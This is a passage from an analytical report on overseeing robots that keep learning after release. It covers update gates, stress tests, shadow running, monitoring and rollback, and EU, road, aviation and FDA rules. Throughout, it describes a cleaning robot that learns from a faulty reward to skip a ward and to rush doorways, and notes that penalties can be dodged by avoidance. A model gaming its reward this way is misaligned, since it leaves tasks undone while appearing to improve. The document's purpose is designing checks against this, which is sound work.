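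Longer runs make this worse. Over the 600 decisions of a ten-minute run, a ratio of only 1.01 at each step multiplies to a weight of about 390. If the old policy never took a particular action, the logs contain no information about what that action would do.

A smaller change to the policy can remedy this. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a version of the method that mixes the new policy with the old one in different proportions and picks the mixture with the highest lower bound. In the example above, an equal mixture would cut the weight from 13,800 to about 130 but give up about half of the change.

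*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this kind of test to cars. The car adopts a candidate policy only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. According to the paper, repeating this should make performance rise steadily. But the rule treats the current policy's estimate as exact, so a worse candidate could pass if that estimate is too low by chance.

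### Stress tests and the option to abstain

In a simulator, the maker can run the candidate policy directly and does not have to reweight old runs. DEPLOY-RL, a program Jang and colleagues built to evaluate policies from simulated stress tests, can approve a policy, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant instead.

DEPLOY-RL concentrates its tests on likely operating conditions in which the policy is close to failing. It needed an average of 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 to 320 for three other gates. Safety violations make up half of its score, the severity of the worst cases 30%, and recovery time 20%. It does not use the training reward.

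From the stress tests, the program predicts a risk p̂ between 0 and 1. It then adds a margin for its own errors, using 500 other policies whose safety it already knows. Each unsafe policy gets an error score of 1 − p̂, which is large if the program had called it safe, and each safe policy gets 0. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 451st as its margin q. This is the *conformal* part of the method, and it leads to three possible decisions:

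- If p̂ + q is at most 0.05, approve the policy.
- If p̂ is above 0.05, reject it.
- Otherwise, abstain.

With q = 0.02, for example, the program would approve a policy with a predicted risk of 0.02, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.08.

DEPLOY-RL had an unsafe approval rate of 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the most accurate competing method. It also reached a firm decision on more policies (88.6% versus 79.8%). Without the option to abstain in uncertain cases, DEPLOY-RL's unsafe approval rate rose to 16.4%.

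These results depend on the simulated conditions matching real ones. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the share at 30% mismatch to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues recommend following the stress tests with shadow running.

The 10% limit in the formal guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the chance that a candidate is both unsafe and approved. If one candidate in ten is unsafe, a gate that approved everything would meet the limit. Similarly, if 49 of the 500 known policies were unsafe and the program had rated them all perfectly safe, the margin q would still be zero. The measured 4.4% is more informative, although it comes from simulated industrial plants rather than robots.

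### Shadow running and limited release

In shadow mode, the new policy receives real sensor readings but cannot move anything. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow mode with isolated testing for robot software. Shadow mode found an average of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 cases of changed behaviour per run that isolated testing had missed. The unstable retrying appeared only under live timing. Isolated testing caught every case in which the robot had become worse at recovering from errors, so shadow mode did not replace it.

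Average agreement with the old policy is a poor way to judge a new one, which could agree on 599 of 600 decisions and differ only on whether to enter a ward. The maker should look at where the policies disagree and what would happen as a result. The logs cannot show those results directly, because the old policy controls the robot, which enters the ward even when the new policy would have turned it back. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also records only the new policy's preferred action, so it would not reveal random exploration.

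A limited release shows the consequences of an update on a few robots. *Physical AI*, a survey of concepts and techniques, gives the example of a fleet that opens vials. A few robots try the new policy under supervision, with hardware and workloads representative of those across the fleet, while others keep the old policy for comparison. Running both policies at once helps separate the effect of the update from the effect of a change in the vials.

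The survey warns that a fleet's average success rate can rise even when robots with one type of gripper get worse. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 95% to 98% on 90 robots with new grippers and lowers it from 95% to 80% on 10 robots with old ones. The fleet average rises to 96.2%, so someone looking only at the average would install the update on all 100 robots.

The tests should also cover the complete installation. For example, new weights might output movements in different units from those the old controller uses, so a policy that worked well in testing could make the wrong movement. The survey therefore recommends recording the weights together with the compatible controller settings, firmware and hardware versions, and each robot's calibration.

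Backup systems can also hide faults. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes robots that can switch to another method when a learned policy fails, so a completed task does not show that the policy worked. The paper's gate for updates checks each skill separately, including skills added by earlier updates, and keeps the old policy if the new one fails.

The result of testing an update can be a recommendation to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. *RoboLineage* (2026) records this recommendation with the evidence and the policy to return to if necessary. An operator must confirm any deployment or rollback.

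### Using the same gate every night

Even a gate that stops most unsafe updates will probably let one through if it tests enough of them. Suppose it passes 5% of unsafe updates, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it stops 50 unsafe updates in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through. If one nightly update in ten is unsafe, the gate will test 50 unsafe updates in about 16 months. To reduce the chance that any of those 50 gets through to 5%, the gate would have to pass only about one unsafe update in 1,000.

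Even at DEPLOY-RL's low rate of unsafe approvals, 4.4%, 50 independent approvals would have about an 89% chance of including at least one unsafe policy. If the mistakes are not independent, the test that approves each update may miss the same fault every night.

A stricter gate rejects more good updates. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on simulated robot arms. It stopped all 12 of the worse policies that they deliberately submitted, but also rejected 22.5% of candidates with no added fault. The researchers acknowledge that the way they calibrated the gate nearly guaranteed the 12 successes. Even without that problem, stopping 12 out of 12 is consistent with a gate that misses up to 22% of bad updates.

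Small losses also accumulate if the gate compares each candidate only with the previous policy. If it allows each policy to clean 1% less than the last, 50 updates could reduce the cleaned area by almost 40%.

### When the gate uses the faulty reward

None of these statistics helps if the gate measures the wrong thing. In the earlier example, after staff moved the furniture in ward B, cleaning the ward earned the robot −1 point an hour on average and skipping it earned 0. A gate that compares average rewards will therefore rate a policy that skips the ward above one that cleans it.

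More data will increase the gate's statistical confidence in this wrong choice. Each cleaning visit earns either +3 or −2, with a standard deviation of 2. After 100 visits, the lower 95% bound on the gain from skipping is 1 − 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.67, which is well above zero. The update therefore passes, even though it loses 6 points an hour by the hospital's values.

A test that uses an old simulation of the ward might reject the same update, because cleaning still earns more reward there than skipping. But once the maker revises the simulation to match the real ward, the faulty update will pass.

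The gate therefore needs measures that do not come from the reward. These must include task success, because a robot can meet many safety limits by doing nothing. Qin and colleagues built a safety filter for their simulated arms and first judged it by how many violations it prevented. It cut violations by 98% to 100% on five tasks and by 34.9% on a sixth, but it also reduced task success to zero on all six. One of its rules put a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and the filter cancelled the arm's whole movement on most steps.

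### Deciding what to test

A maker can choose better measures by listing what could go wrong before it writes the reward. Imrie and colleagues did this for a simulated delivery vehicle by following AMLAS-RL, a six-stage procedure.

| Stage | What the developers do | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Derive safety requirements from hazards to the whole system | Limits on failed arrivals, time in unsafe zones and collisions |
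| 2. Safety requirements | Put them in a form that engineers can use for the learned part | No rewording, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plan the training, internal tests and separate verification | Random layouts, plus a verification plan hidden from the developers |
| 4. Model learning | Choose a reward, train and test the policy, and record the choices | 500 training episodes, then 1,000 trials |
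| 5. Verification | Have a separate team look for failures | Random trials, trials near the obstacle and a mathematical model |
| 6. Deployment | Test the policy within the whole system and log its mistakes | Not reached, because the vehicle failed some trials near the obstacle |

AMLAS-RL requires developers to record the reward function, but Imrie and colleagues advise assuming that it gives very little information about the vehicle's overall behaviour. Developers can also train several policies on different rewards and use the safety requirements to choose between the policies.

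The verification team built its mathematical model from another 5,000 trials. The model predicted successful arrivals in 60.4% of missions, collisions in 5.8% and an average of 17.52 steps in unsafe zones. These results would have passed. Neither the random trials nor the model revealed the weakness near the obstacle.

The formal check also appears to contain a mistake. In the paper, state 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival, but the printed test requires state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%. A vehicle would therefore pass only if it crashed in most missions and rarely arrived. The reported results suggest that the team ran the right test, but the apparent error, like the extra minus sign in the paper's reward formula, shows that the tests need checking as well as the reward.

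AMLAS-RL is iterative, so a maker could repeat its later stages for each batch update. It gives no procedure for a policy that keeps changing after stage 6, although its log of mistakes would be useful evidence about such a policy.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed way to find hazards. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control and does not assume that a part has broken. For each control action, analysts check whether the machine could cause harm by failing to take the action, taking it when it shouldn't, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

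Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. They split the mission into three parts (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and concentrated on obstacle avoidance.

With no wind, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance movements that were too weak or too strong.

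Despite the 100% success rate, the drone sometimes came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, even with only one tree and no wind. The researchers had listed this as a hazard, but they still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those in training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. This seems too generous, because the drone had already broken its minimum distance and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

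The researchers used the RL-STPA analysis to add a penalty for flying too close and more training in wind, but they do not report whether these changes worked. In RL-STPA, the reward is therefore something to correct when tests reveal a hazard. The method analyses a trained policy, and the researchers leave monitoring during operation to future work.

Its question about missing actions is particularly useful for the hospital cleaning robot. An analyst who asks what happens if the robot never enters a ward will identify a duty that a motion filter doesn't check, and can add it to the tests for every update.

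### Monitoring the robot in service

Testing cannot cover every change in the hospital, so staff also need measures that can reveal a problem after an update is released. Useful measures would include the area cleaned, the time since each ward was last cleaned, near misses, interventions by staff or the safety filter, and complaints.

The area cleaned needs to be recorded separately for each ward. If a hospital has 20 equal wards and the robot stops cleaning one, total coverage falls only from 100% to 95%. An alarm set at 90% would not go off, although coverage of that ward would be zero. An alarm that goes off when a ward passes the 24-hour limit between cleanings warns staff even sooner, because they do not need to wait for a trend.

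Near misses can reveal a change in risk sooner than collisions because they are more common. Suppose a robot normally has 20 near misses a week, but has 40 in one week after an update. If near misses occur independently, chance alone would produce 40 or more in less than one week in 10,000. If collisions are a hundred times rarer, doubling the risk raises the expected number in ten weeks from two to four. Even without a change in risk, about one ten-week period in seven would have at least four collisions, so staff could wait months for clear evidence.

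As with filter interventions, staff should compare near misses with the distance driven and the wards visited, in case the count has fallen because the robot is avoiding busy places. Complaints arrive late and are incomplete. For example, nurses may mop the floor themselves without reporting anything. But complaints do not depend on the robot's sensors, and they can reveal a problem nobody thought to measure.

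Adding these measures to the reward may improve the robot, but a penalty for near misses has the same drawback as one for filter interventions, since the robot can avoid it by staying away. Using the same measure to choose among hundreds of updates has a similar effect, because it favours policies that happen to score well on it. It is therefore sensible to keep some checks, such as surprise inspections of the floors, out of both the reward and the nightly gate.

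### Rolling back an update

When monitoring shows a problem, the maker needs to stop the roll-out and restore an earlier policy. Qin and colleagues tested an automatic detector that looks for a dip in performance after a bad update. It caught 9 of 12 bad updates but missed all three in one series of training runs. Rollback should therefore not depend on an automatic alarm alone.

To be able to roll back an update, the maker has to keep the old weights together with the software, settings and calibration that worked with them. *Physical AI* recommends checking the calibration and running a physical test before a robot returns to work. Rollback cannot undo damage already done; the survey's example is a spilled sample.

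The old policy may also no longer suit its surroundings, since Qin and colleagues point out that restoring a policy's weights does not restore the conditions in which it performed well. The robot's memory can also cause problems if it describes a policy that has since changed. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, the robot keeps written advice about what its policy can do, and this advice remains when the policy changes. After each change, the system therefore marks any warning against using the policy as unverified, so that the robot can test the skill again.

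If the robot keeps learning from the same faulty reward, it can soon repeat the behaviour that led to the rollback. Suppose the hospital restores the policy that cleaned ward B and its original estimate that each visit earns 2 points, but leaves the furniture where it is. On average, the estimate will fall below zero again after 11 visits. At one visit an hour, the robot will again stop visiting the ward within half a day, unless the maker first corrects the reward or switches off the learning.

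## What the rules for machinery, road vehicles and aircraft allow

European machinery law allows a hospital cleaning robot to keep learning after it is sold. From January 2027, the maker will have to prevent changes in the robot that could injure someone, but the law gives the maker much less reason to ensure that the robot still cleans where it should. The rules for cars and aircraft leave less room for learning in service, because an authority approves a particular design before the public can use it.

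### The Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive. It will also apply in Northern Ireland, whose Department for the Economy still gave that date in August 2026 in its *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

The Regulation covers a commercial cleaning robot but not most household appliances for domestic use, which come under EU rules on electrical and radio equipment. A home robot vacuum can therefore fall outside the Regulation even if it learns in the same way as the hospital's robot. The Regulation also excludes motor vehicles and aircraft, but not machinery mounted on them, such as a crane on a lorry.

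A robot that reaches the market before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale under the old directive. It might then keep learning for years without ever having to meet the new requirements on learning. If it proves dangerous, the authorities can still make the maker correct, withdraw or recall it.

Taylor Wessing's *Redline version Machinery Regulation* (2022), a law firm's marked-up copy of the draft, lists concerns about the old directive, including that software updates can change how a machine behaves after its sale, and that makers may be unable to fully assess the risks of machine learning before they sell the product. The Regulation leaves that assessment to the maker and extends it to ways the machine may later change.

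At the time of sale, the maker of a self-evolving machine has to consider the hazards it can foresee from the machine's "intended evolution". This requirement's scope depends on what "intended" describes. The maker of the cleaning robot intends it to learn, but does not intend it to rush at doorways and leave a safety filter to brake in time. If "intended" describes the particular behaviour, the requirement does not cover reward hacking, because nobody wants the behaviour that results. If it describes the capacity to learn, the maker has to consider what a faulty reward could teach the robot.

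The broader reading makes more sense in a safety law, and the maker has a general duty to identify the machine's hazards anyway. A maker would also struggle to argue that reward hacking was unforeseeable after so many published examples, such as the circling boat and the crash-tolerant driving rewards.

### What the robot may change about itself

Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's safety requirements, on control systems, allows a machine to change its own settings or rules, including while it learns, unless the changes could lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must prevent such changes. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter those limits in a hazardous way.

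"Could lead to" is a demanding test for a learned policy, because even a tiny change can remove most of the assurance that earlier tests gave. The maker therefore can't meet the requirement just by keeping each update small. It could put a safety filter that the learner can't alter between the policy and the motors, or test every update before the robot uses it. The Regulation requires prevention, so monitoring and rollback, which act after a change has taken effect, are useful only as additions to these measures.

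Some filters would need closer examination. AutoSafe, for example, lets the learner delay the backup controller's early interventions. A maker using it would have to show that the delay could not create a hazard, or lock that setting before release.

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must meet extra requirements. The table shows how these and the general rule on changes apply to a robot that rushes at doorways and one that skips ward B.

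| Requirement in section 1.2.1 | Robot that rushes at doorways | Robot that skips ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent self-made changes that could lead to hazardous situations | Applies, because someone could be hurt | Applies only if the dirty floor counts as a hazard of the machine |
| Perform no actions beyond the defined task and movement space | Little help unless the maker's definition limits speed | Little help, because the robot does less than its task |
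| Record the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year | Captures the filter's braking | Captures nothing useful if the filter never has to act |
| Make correction possible at all times, to maintain safety | Staff must be able to correct it | Staff may be able to correct it, but first have to notice |

The records would only partly help an investigator after an accident. The one-year rule covers only safety systems, and the cleaning policy is not one if a separate filter protects people. A five-year log covers only versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The maker could therefore keep a complete history of the filter but no copy of the policy that sent the robot towards the nurse.

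Section 1.1.9 partly fills this gap by requiring the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration. That could include a change the robot makes to its own weights, but evidence that a change took place is much less useful than a copy of the old policy. The rules also require the two logs only so that an authority can check the maker's compliance on request, and they give the injured nurse no right to see the logs.

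### Does skipping a ward go beyond the "defined task"?

The rule forbids a self-evolving control system from making the machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A cleaning robot would break this rule if it learned to push furniture out of its way or to use the lift to reach a floor outside its plan. A robot that turns round outside ward B would not break it, because the robot stays in its permitted space and does nothing that its task excludes.

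The wording restricts actions that go *beyond* the task, which doesn't easily cover leaving part of it out. A lawyer for the hospital could still argue that the robot has replaced the task the maker defined, cleaning every ward, with a different one, cleaning every ward except one.

The drafting history also suggests a limit on what a robot may learn. A recital in the 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)202*, describes collaborative robots that work on defined tasks yet "can learn to perform new actions in this context". If the defined task sets the limit, the rule prevents the robot from going beyond that task but does not require the robot to finish it.

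The hospital has a better argument under other parts of the Regulation. The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a dirty ward can spread infection. However, the maker has to identify the hazards that the machine itself may generate, and the robot did not introduce the germs. The argument is stronger if the robot leaves a half-cleaned floor wet, or if the hospital has stopped using human cleaners because the maker promised daily cleaning.

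Machines must also be "fit for their function", even where a particular hazard does not exist. A cleaning robot that refuses to clean is hardly fit for its function. The maker could reply that the requirement concerns design and construction, that the robot cleaned every ward when it was sold, and that a health and safety law does not guarantee clean floors. However, the maker's instructions must explain how to keep the machine fit for purpose throughout its lifetime. For a robot that learns, they could reasonably tell the hospital to check when each ward was last cleaned.

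None of this clearly requires the robot to keep cleaning. A hospital that wants this requirement should put it in the purchase contract, for example as a maximum of 24 hours between cleanings, with a right to switch off the learning if the robot exceeds that limit.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine after its sale takes on the manufacturer's duties and must show that the machine still complies. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

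Skipping ward B would almost certainly not qualify, since it requires no new guard and doesn't make the robot less stable. Even a robot that had learned to drive dangerously might not qualify if an engineer could fix the problem by lowering a speed limit in its software. A maker can also argue that it planned the learning and therefore foresaw the resulting changes, though this is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody could have foreseen the dangerous driving. It is also unclear which person made the modification when a robot modifies itself.

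The definition best suits cases where someone fits a larger arm to an old machine. For a learning robot, the duty to prevent hazardous changes gives much more protection, because it applies whether or not the maker planned the changes.

### Is a frozen policy "self-evolving"?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", although the term's meaning affects who has to inspect a machine. Annex I, Part A lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these products, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products, must examine the safety system. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm this requirement.

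Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers even a neural network that stopped learning before its release, because behaviour that comes from training is hard to predict. By this reasoning, a frozen reinforcement learning policy would count too. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it stands to gain from a broad reading, but its argument is still worth considering.

One part of the Regulation supports this, because it lets the European Commission add a high-risk category to Part A when existing risk-assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. That uncertainty affects frozen neural networks as well as those that keep learning.

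The rest of the wording fits a narrower reading better. The risk assessment requirement refers to an *evolution* during the machine's lifecycle, and section 1.2.1 refers to changes during a learning phase. A frozen network can behave unexpectedly, but it does not evolve in either sense. If lawmakers had meant to cover every trained model, they could have written "machine learning" without "self-evolving".

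Four European manufacturers' associations asked for a delay because they found the term unclear. CECE, CECIMO, EGMF and FEM's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) proposed that the entries for self-evolving systems should not apply until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled their meaning. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, arguing that machines whose safety depends on AI need independent assessment. In early 2026 the industry groups dropped the AI part of their request without giving a reason.

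The guidance was still unfinished in April 2026, when the Machinery Expert Group discussed its progress. Draft chapters on the safety requirements are available, but IBF Solutions warns that they may change before official publication.

The dispute matters mainly for batch updates, because a robot that changes its own policy during operation is self-evolving on any reading. Between updates, the policy is frozen. On the narrow reading, a maker could therefore send out a new policy every month without the extra rules for self-evolving machines applying, even though the robot's behaviour could change as much as it would through online learning. The general rules on hazardous situations would still apply, but nobody outside the company would have to examine the learning.

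The same is true of a robot that does learn online, if a conventional filter with fixed rules performs the safety functions. The entries in Part A concern learned systems that *ensure safety functions*, and a policy that only decides where to clean does not. This gives makers a good incentive to keep learning out of safety functions such as braking. It also means that a cleaning policy can change from version to version without an independent assessor examining its reward function.

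### The AI Act, and what the Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to deal with *feedback loops*, in which a biased output influences the data that the system later learns from. A clear example is the robot that stays out of ward B and so never corrects its low estimate of the ward.

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements) after a substantial modification. The Act defines this term differently from the Machinery Regulation. Under Article 3, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance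 that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

A provider cannot list every policy that a robot might learn, but it can describe limits, such as SafeAdapt's box of permitted weights or a range of acceptable test results. A statement that the robot "may improve over time" should not be enough, because it determines nothing in advance. The value of the exemption also depends on what the provider measures. If the provider promises in its documentation only that the average reward will not fall, the policy that abandons ward B is a permitted improvement.

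Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the Act's list that contains products with their own safety regimes, such as cars and aircraft. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to these products.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the rule on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so its exemption for pre-determined changes will not automatically apply to machinery. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification remains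 in force.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses of AI |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products that it still covers directly |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

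Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly does the job of mechanical safeguards, and workers can die if the AI fails. The practical benefit, described in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, is that a manufacturer should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. How much protection workers lose depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to adopt. For machines that learn, the loss may be small because section 1.2.1 already deals with hazardous changes they make to themselves more directly than Article 15 does.

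The cleaning robot would probably fall outside the new requirements, which will cover only high-risk systems. According to the UK government memorandum published by the Department for the Economy, a machine's AI must meet two conditions to be high-risk. The AI must serve as a safety component or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that normally needs independent assessment. According to the memorandum, relatively few machines are expected to meet both conditions for now. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for service efficiency or performance optimisation has no safety function. A policy that plans cleaning routes behind a conventional filter appears to fit this description.

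The AI Act's description of feedback loops fits the case of the neglected ward very well, but the related obligation is unlikely to apply to the robot involved.

### Road vehicles

In Europe and many other places, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of car before selling it. The approval covers a particular design. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, gives manufacturers a way to change a car's software without losing that approval.

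The manufacturer has to run a *software update management system*, which the authority audits. For each update, the manufacturer works out whether the software affects any approved system or changes what the car can do. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The manufacturer also keeps a record of the approved software versions, with data such as checksums to show whether the software in a car still matches the approved version.

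This suits batch updates well. A fleet operator can train a new driving policy, compare it with the approved one and present the evidence before any car uses it. Online learning fits badly because the Regulation treats an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own weights receives no such package. Its weights would no longer match the record after its first drive, and after a month each car of the same type could have a different policy.

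The Regulation counts changes to configuration parameters as part of an update, and a network's weights determine how the car drives. If a manufacturer argued that the authority had approved the learning algorithm and that the weights are merely data, the authority would have good reason to reject the argument.

A UN working party adopted draft general rules for automated driving in January 2026 and sent them to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. In addition to the safety case described earlier, the draft requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Those reports could show that an update had made a car more dangerous, but they are less likely to show that a vehicle had stopped doing something it should. For instance, a driverless shuttle rewarded for punctuality might learn to skip a stop where wheelchair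 users take longer to board, while still driving safely.

Two voluntary documents go into more detail about learned systems. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety risks from AI in production road vehicles, including errors in the AI and cases where it does not perform well enough. It addresses training data, testing and measures during operation. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full international standard. Manufacturers can use it to organise their evidence, but following it does not replace type approval.

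UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case and leaves the developer to justify most of the numbers in it. The developer must also choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold in service. Suppose a safety case claims that a car brakes hard for a pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 kilometres. If the rate rises to twice in 10,000 kilometres after an update, the claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to find out why.

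This is the most useful idea in the road-vehicle documents for a machine that learns, because it ties monitoring to the argument that justified the release. The cleaning robot's maker could apply it by claiming that the robot visits each ward every 24 hours and then measuring whether it does. But UL 4600 is about safety, so it would not require a developer to include a claim about clean floors or wheelchair users.

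### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to decide whether it can accept a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. It has to decide separately whether an approved aircraft may keep changing its policy in service. A developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before submitting it, so that nothing learns in flight. A system could also keep learning in flight from labelled examples, without any reward.

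EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, is guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works in a team with one. It covers *supervised* learning, from labelled examples, and *unsupervised* learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning to later work. It also assumes that the model is trained beforehand and frozen when EASA approves it. A developer therefore cannot use the guidance to justify an aircraft that learns as it flies (online learning), whichever kind of learning it uses.

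In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into formal specifications with a proposal called NPA 2025-07, which also concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning. The proposal is a consultation document and does not authorise any flights. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, so the guidance is still changing.

EASA could accept reinforcement learning for training and still not allow an aircraft to learn in service. To approve online learning, the agency would need evidence about every policy the aircraft might reach, rather than about the single set of weights in a frozen policy. The total-variation calculation shows why tests of the original policy cannot supply that evidence.

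An applicant might be able to rely partly on run-time assurance, in which a monitor and a trusted backup limit the behaviour of a complex aircraft function. ASTM International, a standards organisation, has a standard practice for this (F3269). The applicant could argue that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe whatever the learned function does. But an aircraft cannot simply stop, as a cleaning robot can, so the applicant would still have to prove that the backup can recover from any situation into which a changed policy might lead the aircraft.

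The Omnibus has little immediate effect on aviation. It widens the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when making certain aviation rules. According to the EU's explanation in the recitals, this is a technical correction, and the aviation authorities keep their existing procedures.

### Approving a plan for changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in setting out how a product that uses machine learning may change after approval. Since a 2022 change in the law, a medical device maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission for each one.

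The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes that the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing each change, with criteria that the new version must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

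The device must keep its intended use. A plan can include both automatic and manual updates, and it can allow devices at different hospitals to change in different ways. But the maker has to explain how it will test and control these changes, so automatic updates still need an update gate. If a new version fails the criteria, the maker should not install it. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

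The FDA's approach and the AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes both let makers avoid repeated approvals if they accept limits on how they can change the product. The FDA's approach has an advantage because the agency reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so no outsider has to check whether the permitted changes are sensible.

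A similar plan would suit the cleaning robot, although the FDA would not regulate it because it is not a medical device. The maker could allow nightly changes to the robot's routes and brush settings but forbid changes to its speed limit near people. With each new policy, the robot would have to clean every ward within 24 hours in a test with the current furniture, and the hospital would keep the old policy until the new one passed.

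The plan would need to require a fresh review before any change to the reward function, since a new reward can redirect all later learning. Its tests would also have to use the hospital's own measures of cleanliness and safety instead of the reward.
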